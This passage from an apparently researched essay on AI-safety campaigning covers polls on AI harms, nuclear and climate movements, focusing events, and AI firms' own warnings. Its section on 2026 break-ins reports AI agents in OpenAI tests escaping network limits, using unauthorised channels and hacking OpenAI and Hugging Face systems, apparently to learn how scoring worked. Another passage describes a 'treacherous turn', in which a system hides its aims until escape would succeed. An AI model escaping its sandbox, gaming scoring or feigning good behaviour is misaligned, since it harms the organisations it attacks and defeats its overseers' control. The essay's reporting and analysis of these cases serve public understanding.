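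Maier and colleagues then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their methods before they collected the data. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, classes this as a failed replication. Whether the victim was identifiable explained an estimated 0% of the variation in donations (95% confidence interval 0% to 0.3%). Another team tested 2,003 Americans in a repeat of a classic experiment by Kogut and Ritov, and found that a single identified victim attracted no more help than a single unidentified one.

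These results can be reconciled, because a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to 0.25% of the variation, which falls just inside Maier's interval. The replication makes a doubling of donations very hard to believe, but it can't exclude an effect as small as the average that Lee and Feeley found. The evidence still supports a slight advantage for identifiable victims, perhaps only in appeals for poor children.

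*Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, also found that larger groups in need tended to receive less help. But nearly all this research compares existing victims with one another, and measures donations rather than political activity. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, came closer to the problem of future victims. In their laboratory, people were more willing to compensate someone who had already lost money than someone who was about to, even though they knew nothing else about either person.

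That finding doesn't fit extinction well, because everyone already knows who the victims would be and the uncertainty is about whether it will happen. So the psychology is less discouraging for AI campaigners than they might expect. They lack witnesses, natural recruits and plaintiffs, but the extra sympathy that a named victim attracts is probably small.

### Which AI harms people say they would act on

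Two studies have directly compared messages about AI. For the Seismic Foundation's paper, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children came second and scored the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last.

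According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, and Transformer repeated this. But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also forced people to choose between themes, so one would have come last even if all six had made people want to march. A weapon of mass destruction built with AI's help is also a catastrophic risk, and that theme scored better, which suggests that people can respond to a future disaster if they recognise what would cause it.

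In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, the lab had planned to measure real actions too, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The scores below for this trial come from a secondhand account.

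| | Seismic Foundation | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| **Measure** | Choice between messages | Willingness to act, as an index |
| **Top theme** | Jobs | Environmental harms (100) |
| **Job loss** | First of six | 58 |
| **Human extinction** | Last of six on average | 14, the lowest score |

The index is probably relative, since the leading harm scores exactly 100, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. The studies also disagree about jobs. The Seismic focus groups may help explain this, because participants cared deeply about work but rarely saw it as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The finding campaigners should take most seriously is that extinction did worst in both countries, under different methods.

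It is less clear what either study implies about behaviour. People who say they will do something are more likely to do it than people who say they won't, but many don't follow through. Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in what they did. Attitudes can predict behaviour even less well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and Tappin, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people on various issues. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes showed no correlation with their effects on behaviour. A message that makes people more worried about AI may therefore not lead them to act. Signing a petition is also quick, so it is weak evidence that someone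 will turn up to a meeting every month.

Opinion has also moved since both message tests. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll that followed several weeks of public warnings by people inside the industry. Almost one in four Britons said that warnings about a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop using it, as did about a third of those aged 18 to 34. Some 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until better safeguards exist, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. People may misjudge why they changed a habit, and using a chatbot less is much easier than organising, but the poll is a reason not to treat the low scores for extinction as permanent.

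### Two movements that began with future victims

Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change also had to warn about harm that mostly hadn't happened. Both movements found present victims, in different ways.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue in a footnote that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover, because bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions more people had lived through the bombing of other cities. They say that people who remembered the war built the movement of the 1950s and 1960s, and that the television film *The Day After* could still draw on that memory in 1983. This is persuasive about the earlier period, but by the 1980s many protesters were too young to remember the war and knew Hiroshima from photographs and school. So a past disaster probably helps a movement, though its members may not need to remember it.

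The nuclear movement also had living victims. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Parents who felt helpless about a future war could object to what their children were drinking, and their alarm helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. But the treaty also removed that grievance. Governments moved their tests underground, the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before, and much of the public movement faded while the arsenals remained. Supporters of the treaty can fairly reply that it made later arms control agreements easier.

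The victims of climate change appeared gradually. When the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had begun, most of the harm was still to come. The lack of victims didn't prevent governments from signing a climate convention four years later, though the convention imposed no binding cuts in emissions. Since then, researchers have learned to estimate how much warming has raised the odds of a particular heatwave. Even this hasn't made everyone feel threatened. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) reports that about 40% of Americans still say climate change has had little or no effect on their own communities.

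Today's heatwaves and the worse ones expected later have the same cause, and cutting emissions reduces both. AI's present harms may not be related to a future catastrophe in this way. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot and a system that escapes human control could both result from companies releasing products whose behaviour they can't reliably predict. But a company might make its chatbot safe for teenagers and still build a system it can't control. Whether campaigners should link the two problems depends on how far the same solution would address both.

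### Joining future harms to present ones

Advocates are already trying issue linkage, which means building support for action on one harm by connecting it to others that people already feel. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) sets out a script that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raises catastrophe. It ends with proposals that include government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and more say for citizens over data centres.

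Leicht thinks a mass movement that links AI safety to other causes would go wrong. Few people, he argues, will join over complicated claims about loss of control, so organisers would have to draw on anger about work, inequality, the environment and technology companies. They would then struggle to keep the movement on its original purpose. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and when the number stops falling they can explain to supporters why they are moving from seatbelts to speed limits. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so AI safety leaders can't show progress on their own issue. With policy requests that also keep changing, they will lose ground to people with simpler grievances. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with AI regulation that does nothing about catastrophe.

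Polling gives him some support. In a King's College London survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and more than half supported guaranteed retraining for displaced workers and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A government could do both without making any AI system safer. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) also predicts that politicians will respond to public pressure with reactive policy.

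McCoy answers in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. On this view, extinction doesn't yet have a place on the agenda to lose, and may only gain one through a coalition. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of unaccountable power in AI companies. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, likewise wants advocates to take "side roads" through people's existing worries. Both assume that people who join over a data centre will come to care about loss of control, and neither offers evidence that they do.

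California provides some evidence that the causes can coexist. In its 2025 session, the legislature passed both the frontier AI law described above and, after the teenagers' deaths, a law on companion chatbots. Concern about children evidently didn't push catastrophic risk aside, though this doesn't show that it helped. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. That answers critics who call extinction a distraction. Leicht fears the reverse, that attention to immediate harms will reduce concern about extinction, and nobody has tested that properly.

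Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a better example of a near grievance leading to something broad. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017, after she had viewed material about self-harm online, gave the campaign for it much of its force, and the Act covers far more than the material she saw. Her case and the test ban suggest that what the victims' remedy leaves behind matters more than how angry people are. The Act left a regulator with continuing powers, while the treaty's ban on atmospheric tests left the bombs in place. AI's present grievances can be sorted in the same way:

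| Grievance | Common demands | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Age limits, crisis safeguards, testing before release, liability | Testing and liability could help; age limits would not |
| Job loss | Retraining, taxes on replacing workers | Little, unless the taxes slow development |
| Data centres | Refusing the site, lower bills, less noise and water use | Little, unless refusals limit total computing power |

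Data centres are the hardest case because opposition to them has by far the strongest constituency. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans oppose having one near their community, and by one count more than 800 local groups are fighting them. Unlike campaigners against extinction, the neighbours have a harm they can describe, a named building to oppose, and a planning board that must vote on it. But most of them want the building to go somewhere else or to stop raising their electricity bills, and a developer can often do either and still train the same model. Refusals would lower the risk of catastrophe only if there were enough of them, in enough countries, to make computing power scarce.

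Linking AI to an existing grievance can also reduce support. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that tracked signatures on Change.org petitions as well as opinions. It concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. An advocate who ties AI to a grievance associated with one party may lose people who would otherwise have signed.

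Leicht accepts some uses of present harms. He prefers separate, narrow organisations that each speak for a real constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. He expects such groups to lend political weight to safety measures from one policy fight to the next. Sherman wants a single broad movement, but both approaches could lead to the same campaign on chatbot deaths, in which bereaved parents ask for independent testing before release and AI safety groups, which also want it, help them get it. This alliance is also fairer to the parents, since nobody has to persuade them that their child's death was really about something else.

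## Waiting for a disaster that changes minds

When a catastrophe has no victims yet, some campaigners expect an accident to persuade people. Other movements have had such accidents. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil along the coast of Alaska in March 1989. An accident involving an AI system might one day also frighten governments into acting. How likely this is depends on what the accident looks like and who is ready to use it. Several AI systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, which provides some evidence.

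### How an accident opens a window

A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem on the public and political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, which examines American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his definition, the event is rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and hits a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so people who like existing policy, and can usually keep a subject off the agenda, have no time to prepare.

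Birkland found that the response to a disaster depended on more than the damage. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with proposals for preventing losses in future ones. Few advocates did the same after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Opponents and supporters of nuclear power were both well organised, so they fought over whether an accident proved that reactors were dangerous or that the safety systems worked.

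John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why preparation matters. Three things usually develop separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists refine for years, and the political mood. A disaster or an election can open a "policy window", in which a prepared group attaches its proposal to the problem everyone is suddenly discussing. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or when they fail to agree and give up. It can also close because the news moves on, the people in office change, or nobody has a workable proposal. Kingdon thought a disaster rarely put a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually had to confirm an existing worry or be one of several similar events.

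### What Three Mile Island changed

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, misread their other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

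The containment building held, and people nearby received on average less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. But the company and the regulator gave confusing accounts, and on the third day the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a reactor and the attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days before the accident.

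Opponents of nuclear power were already organised when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. Two years earlier, police had arrested more than 1,400 of them for occupying the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In May 1979 at least 65,000 people marched in Washington, and a rally in New York that September drew around 200,000. President Carter appointed a commission, which blamed the attitudes of the industry and its regulator as well as the equipment. The regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and then required better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants.

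American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often credit with ending the growth of nuclear power in the United States. They ordered about 40 in 1973 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, and building costs, interest rates and safety requirements had all risen. The accident made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to complete, and helped to persuade some utilities to cancel them. Even so, dozens of reactors opened afterwards, and American nuclear output roughly doubled during the 1980s.

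The accident therefore changed how companies ran reactors more than whether they ran them, and the industry was already losing customers when it happened. AI companies' revenue and investment, by contrast, are growing very fast, so an accident of the same severity would probably do less to stop them.

Three Mile Island also had a forerunner. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was unharmed because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the firm that supplied both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

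### When the decisive accident may be the last

Engineers could learn from Three Mile Island because everyone survived it. An AI accident bad enough to settle the argument about AI's dangers might leave nobody able to act on the lesson. People would have to learn from smaller incidents instead, as the nuclear industry could have learned from Davis-Besse. AI safety advocates call an AI incident of this kind a warning shot if it is serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. A warning shot helps only if it resembles the catastrophe people need to prevent and they recognize the similarity.

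**No warning shot comes.** If an AI system could predict that people would shut it down after a failed escape, it would have a reason to behave well until an escape was likely to succeed. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. If he is right, a long period without incidents would be poor evidence of safety. But the argument assumes a system that plans very well, and weaker systems may make clumsy attempts first. Misuse could also come without warning, since the first engineered pandemic might itself be the catastrophe.

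**People read the incident as a bug that engineers can fix.** They are often right, which makes the exceptions hard to spot. A company can fix the flaw that let a system escape without changing whatever led the system to look for a way out. The next system may then find another way out that nobody has thought of.

**It drives a harmful response.** The Soviet Union's first atomic test caused the kind of alarm in Washington that campaigners hope for, but a few months later Truman overruled his scientific advisers and chose to develop the more powerful hydrogen bomb. An AI system that breaks into well-defended computers demonstrates a danger, but also a capability that armies and intelligence agencies would want before their rivals get it.

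### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to Yeni Şafak, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

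Other cases followed. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

The July attack only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and rare, and it revealed that worse harm was possible. But nobody died, the direct victim was a technology company, and there was little for television to show. The public also learned about it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and independent reports came out in late August.

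The incident did resemble the danger that campaigners describe, because the agents worked together to attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. So it was a warning shot, at least for systems of this generation. Some facts also support the view that engineers can fix the problem. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so it was no surprise that they tried to hack, and better isolation would have kept them away from Hugging Face. OpenAI itself later described the incident as a warning about increasingly capable agents, and the companies paused some of their training and testing.

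The political response was quick but mostly without legal force. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. In early October the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed AI company staff. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating the industry, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. If Kingdon is right about why windows close, such an accord could help close one by letting officials say they have dealt with the problem.

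There is less evidence of the third case. Trump has said he won't put brakes on AI, but he already favoured fast development before the break-ins, so they can't explain his position.

Protests didn't visibly grow after the July attack. More than 300 people had marched past the London offices of AI companies in February, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest to date, and another London march after the attack drew hundreds. These counts are too rough to rule out a modest increase, but neither march came close to the size of the 1979 crowds.

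### What the polls can attribute to the break-ins

Most polls on the subject date from after the incidents, and a single poll taken after an event can't show that the event changed opinion. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

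Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the July attack. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората* on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. The March figure was already well above the previous year's, so much of the increase came before the attack. The question is an imperfect measure of the attack's effect, since someone could become frightened of rogue agents and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work, but it allows a direct comparison, which shows no rise.

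A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, found that 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The August poll was also taken after the attack, so the comparison misses any immediate effect. If the August sample was of similar size, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

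Even if concern did rise in September, the break-ins were not the only possible cause. A researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned that month, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which shows wide press attention to the companies' warnings rather than to the attack. Other possible causes had nothing to do with rogue agents. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026).

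After an attack by unsupervised agents, more Americans were also worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing harm (33%) in a Quinnipiac poll, contrary to what campaigners might have expected. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

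Focusing events are supposed to raise an issue's salience, which is how important people rate it compared with other issues, not which side they take. Four polls from 2026 measured the salience of AI in the United States in very different ways. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff. Gallup (2026) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, as it has for decades. The other two are an Emerson poll, cited here from a secondhand account in UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

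| Poll | Date | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News | Spring | Congressional staff choose the three issues that will matter most to voters | 6% chose AI or data centres |
| Gallup | 1–19 July | People name the most important problem in their own words | Under 0.5% named advances in computers or technology |
| Emerson | September | Voters' important issues | AI regulation came just behind immigration and petrol prices |
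| Pew Research Center | 28 September–4 October | Voters rate 16 issues separately | 44% called AI very important, placing it 11th |

The 0.5% and 44% in this table come from different questions, so they don't show a rise. Gallup respondents have to think of AI unprompted and put it ahead of inflation, while Pew respondents can call all 16 issues very important. Emerson's ranking suggests that AI is more salient than Pew's does, but it depends on which issues were listed. A Gallup reading from late 2026 would be the best test of whether AI has become more salient, and Pew's result suggests that AI would rank well below the economy.

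One survey suggests that the politics were still open when the attack happened. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults surveyed on 6–12 July agreed with neither party on AI policy. Three months later, 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of those who preferred Republicans. Because the questions were different, the results don't prove that the issue became more partisan. But a campaigner who wants allies in both parties should watch the gap between these two groups of voters.

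### A film in place of a disaster

Fiction can show people a whole catastrophe without anyone having to live through it. The best-known attempt is *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear war and its aftermath in Kansas and Missouri, broadcast by ABC on 20 November 1983. About 100 million Americans watched it, according to *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation that urges AI campaigners to learn from the nuclear freeze movement.

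In a Gallup survey begun a few days later, 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July and more than named any other problem. *Freeze AI!* attributes the jump mainly to discussion of the film. The timing supports this, but other frightening events also took place in the five months between the surveys. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. In November new American missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast. The film probably accounts for some of the increase, but nobody can say how much from two surveys so far apart.

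The film's audience was also unusually well prepared. About a million people had rallied in New York in June 1982, and a freeze activist led the film's publicity campaign without ABC's knowledge. The film seems to have changed how much people thought about nuclear war more than what they wanted done about it. Polls already showed at least 70% support for a freeze. The political scientist William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions.

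The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Within days he was talking to his secretary of state about proposing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. But he had already said on the radio in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so the film may have made him more determined, but it didn't give him the idea.

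An AI campaigner would find it hard to repeat the effect of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war. Three networks dominated American television then, and no drama today could expect 100 million viewers in one evening. Viewers also knew that nuclear weapons existed and had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so they only had to imagine the same destruction on a larger scale. A film about AI would also have to overcome viewers' association of the subject with the killer robots of earlier films. It might still work on a small audience of officials, and Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* is a reason to try that first.

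### Whether to organise before the window opens

da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement has to be able to turn a sudden opportunity into political change before the opportunity comes. They borrow an idea from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event brings out far more people than a movement normally has. Such a moment is brief, and in their view only an existing movement can use it. They count this ability among five conditions for an international pause. The others are a visible public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, and a policy framework ready to use.

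The history mostly supports them, although it doesn't show that the prepared group has to be a protest movement. Three Mile Island brought out large crowds because organisers had spent years opposing reactors. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Germany, with its long history of anti-nuclear protest, shut its oldest reactors within days and then legislated to close the rest, while Britain went on planning new ones. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to leave nuclear power and had only recently extended its deadlines, so the government could return to an existing plan. In Birkland's study, the groups that used earthquakes to advance policy were insiders, scientists and engineers who had proposals.

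People in AI safety also disagree about whether small protests are good preparation. Defenders say that they train organisers and that large protests nearly always rest on earlier work. Doubters point to protests that grew very quickly, such as the online revolt of January 2012 against SOPA, an American bill on internet piracy. They add that a group whose numbers stay flat for months may not be about to grow, and that passers-by who see two dozen people with alarming placards may decide the cause is eccentric. Defenders can correctly reply that the SOPA protest drew on established digital rights groups and on websites with millions of users, but this is a better argument for building networks than for holding small protests.

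The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this either. PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries before the July attack, yet no whirlwind of protest followed. Perhaps the attack was too abstract to bring people out, or perhaps PauseAI was too small to reach those who were alarmed. An organisation preparing for an event it can't date also needs enough money to keep going until it happens. PauseAI had spent under $600,000 since 2023 and expected its money to last only until October 2026, just when interest in the break-ins might have been useful.

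Some preparation takes little effort and is useful whether or not a disaster would change minds. Before anything happens, campaigners could draft a bill, train speakers and agree with sympathetic legislators on which kinds of incident should lead to which measures. If they had agreed in spring 2026 that an unauthorised break-in by AI agents should trigger an independent investigation, OpenAI and its critics would have had less room in July to argue about whether the attack was serious enough to need one.

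## An admired industry that announces the danger itself

The leading AI developers mostly don't deny that their products could be catastrophic. OpenAI admitted within days that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Cigarette companies, by contrast, publicly denied for more than forty years that their product caused cancer. Campaigners against tobacco, and later against oil companies, gained a lot by proving such denials were dishonest.

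### How exposure worked against tobacco and oil

On 4 January 1954 the main American cigarette companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. Researchers had recently caused tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' skin. The companies replied that scientists disagreed about what caused lung cancer and that nobody had proved smoking was a cause. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research through a new committee.

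*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes what followed. The committee funded respectable scientists, often to study other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity. The companies could then say that they supported research and that the question was still open. As long as the argument continued, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and legislators had a reason to wait, so the companies didn't have to win it. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. Some of the same scientists took part in later disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds distribute about $45 million for research, then co-founded an institute that cast doubt on global warming. Oreskes and Conway think that he and his allies acted mainly out of Cold War hostility to regulation.

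Once lawsuits had forced the companies to release internal documents, even jurors who couldn't assess a study of lung cancer could see that the companies had lied. The lie also weakened the defence that smokers had chosen the risk, because nobody can freely accept a risk that the seller hides. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Florida had already told teenagers, in its 1998 "truth" advertising campaign, that the industry was manipulating them. The share of middle-school pupils who smoked fell from 18.5% to 15% in a year, but cigarette prices rose in the same period, so the fall can't all be attributed to the campaign.

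The approach was less effective against oil companies. To win in court, campaigners must show that a company broke a law, even if they can prove it deceived people. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company's later advertisements stressed how uncertain the science was. Journalists reported this in 2015. New York's attorney general later sued Exxon, accusing it of misleading investors about the cost of climate rules, but Exxon won at trial in 2019.

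### Companies that predict the disaster themselves

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly warned about his own industry's products. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which he described a "real danger" of damage to civilisation. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI's capabilities because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, which could outrun people's ability to control them. He gave a second reason after the Hugging Face breach, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

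He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and speed limits, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026).

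Employees had used the same phrase in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed. It warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The headline of Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore overstates the request.

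Some companies have also held back work. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the break-ins, though Fortune (2026) reported that both were said to be building more powerful models at the same time. Anthropic then delayed its next system's pretraining, the first main stage of making a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

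A campaigner who obtained a secret Anthropic memo predicting disaster would therefore be revealing something the company's chief executive has already published. But not every AI company is as open about the danger. When the staff letter appeared, Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. A company can also admit a general danger while denying that its product hurt a particular person, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. Exposure may still work when a company stays quiet or disputes a specific harm.

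### What campaigners gain and lose from the admission

The main gain for campaigners is expert testimony. Anti-smoking campaigners waited decades for insiders such as Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco research executive who spoke out on television in 1996, whereas AI campaigners can quote current chief scientists at AI companies. The warnings could also matter in court after an accident, because a company that has publicly predicted a harm can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

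However, a warning can also work as marketing, because saying that a system might take over the internet implies that it is powerful. Quartz called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, readings of the September essay ranged from a ploy to promote Anthropic's share sale to a proposal that fell far short. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects people who already trust Amodei to see responsible leadership in the essay, and people who don't to see a sales pitch. If so, quoting Amodei may do little to persuade the undecided.

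Anthropic announced the training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading in November. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that the shares rose about 9% that day. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be costly. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell the same day, after Amodei mentioned in his new essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Some investors seem to have read the safety essay mainly for news about Anthropic's product.

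Even so, marketing can't easily explain why more than a thousand employees signed the letter, or why a company would postpone its next model. One test of a company's sincerity is how much it gives up. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waited that long alone could lose ground to its rivals. That is a fair argument for a law, but it also shows that competition leaves companies little room for caution without one.

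Warnings can also make a company look responsible and help it shape the rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract good staff and competitors copy those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also speeding up the race to build superintelligence, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate.

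Karpf argued in September that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and would let the industry regulate itself. The November essay partly answers him. It proposes giving the government power to block unsafe models, letting states pass stricter laws than Congress, and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be unlikely to propose all three.

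But Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is awkward for campaigners who want one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A supporter of the bill who cites Amodei as an expert on the danger will have to explain why he is wrong about the remedy. Anti-smoking campaigners didn't have this problem while tobacco companies denied that smoking was harmful.

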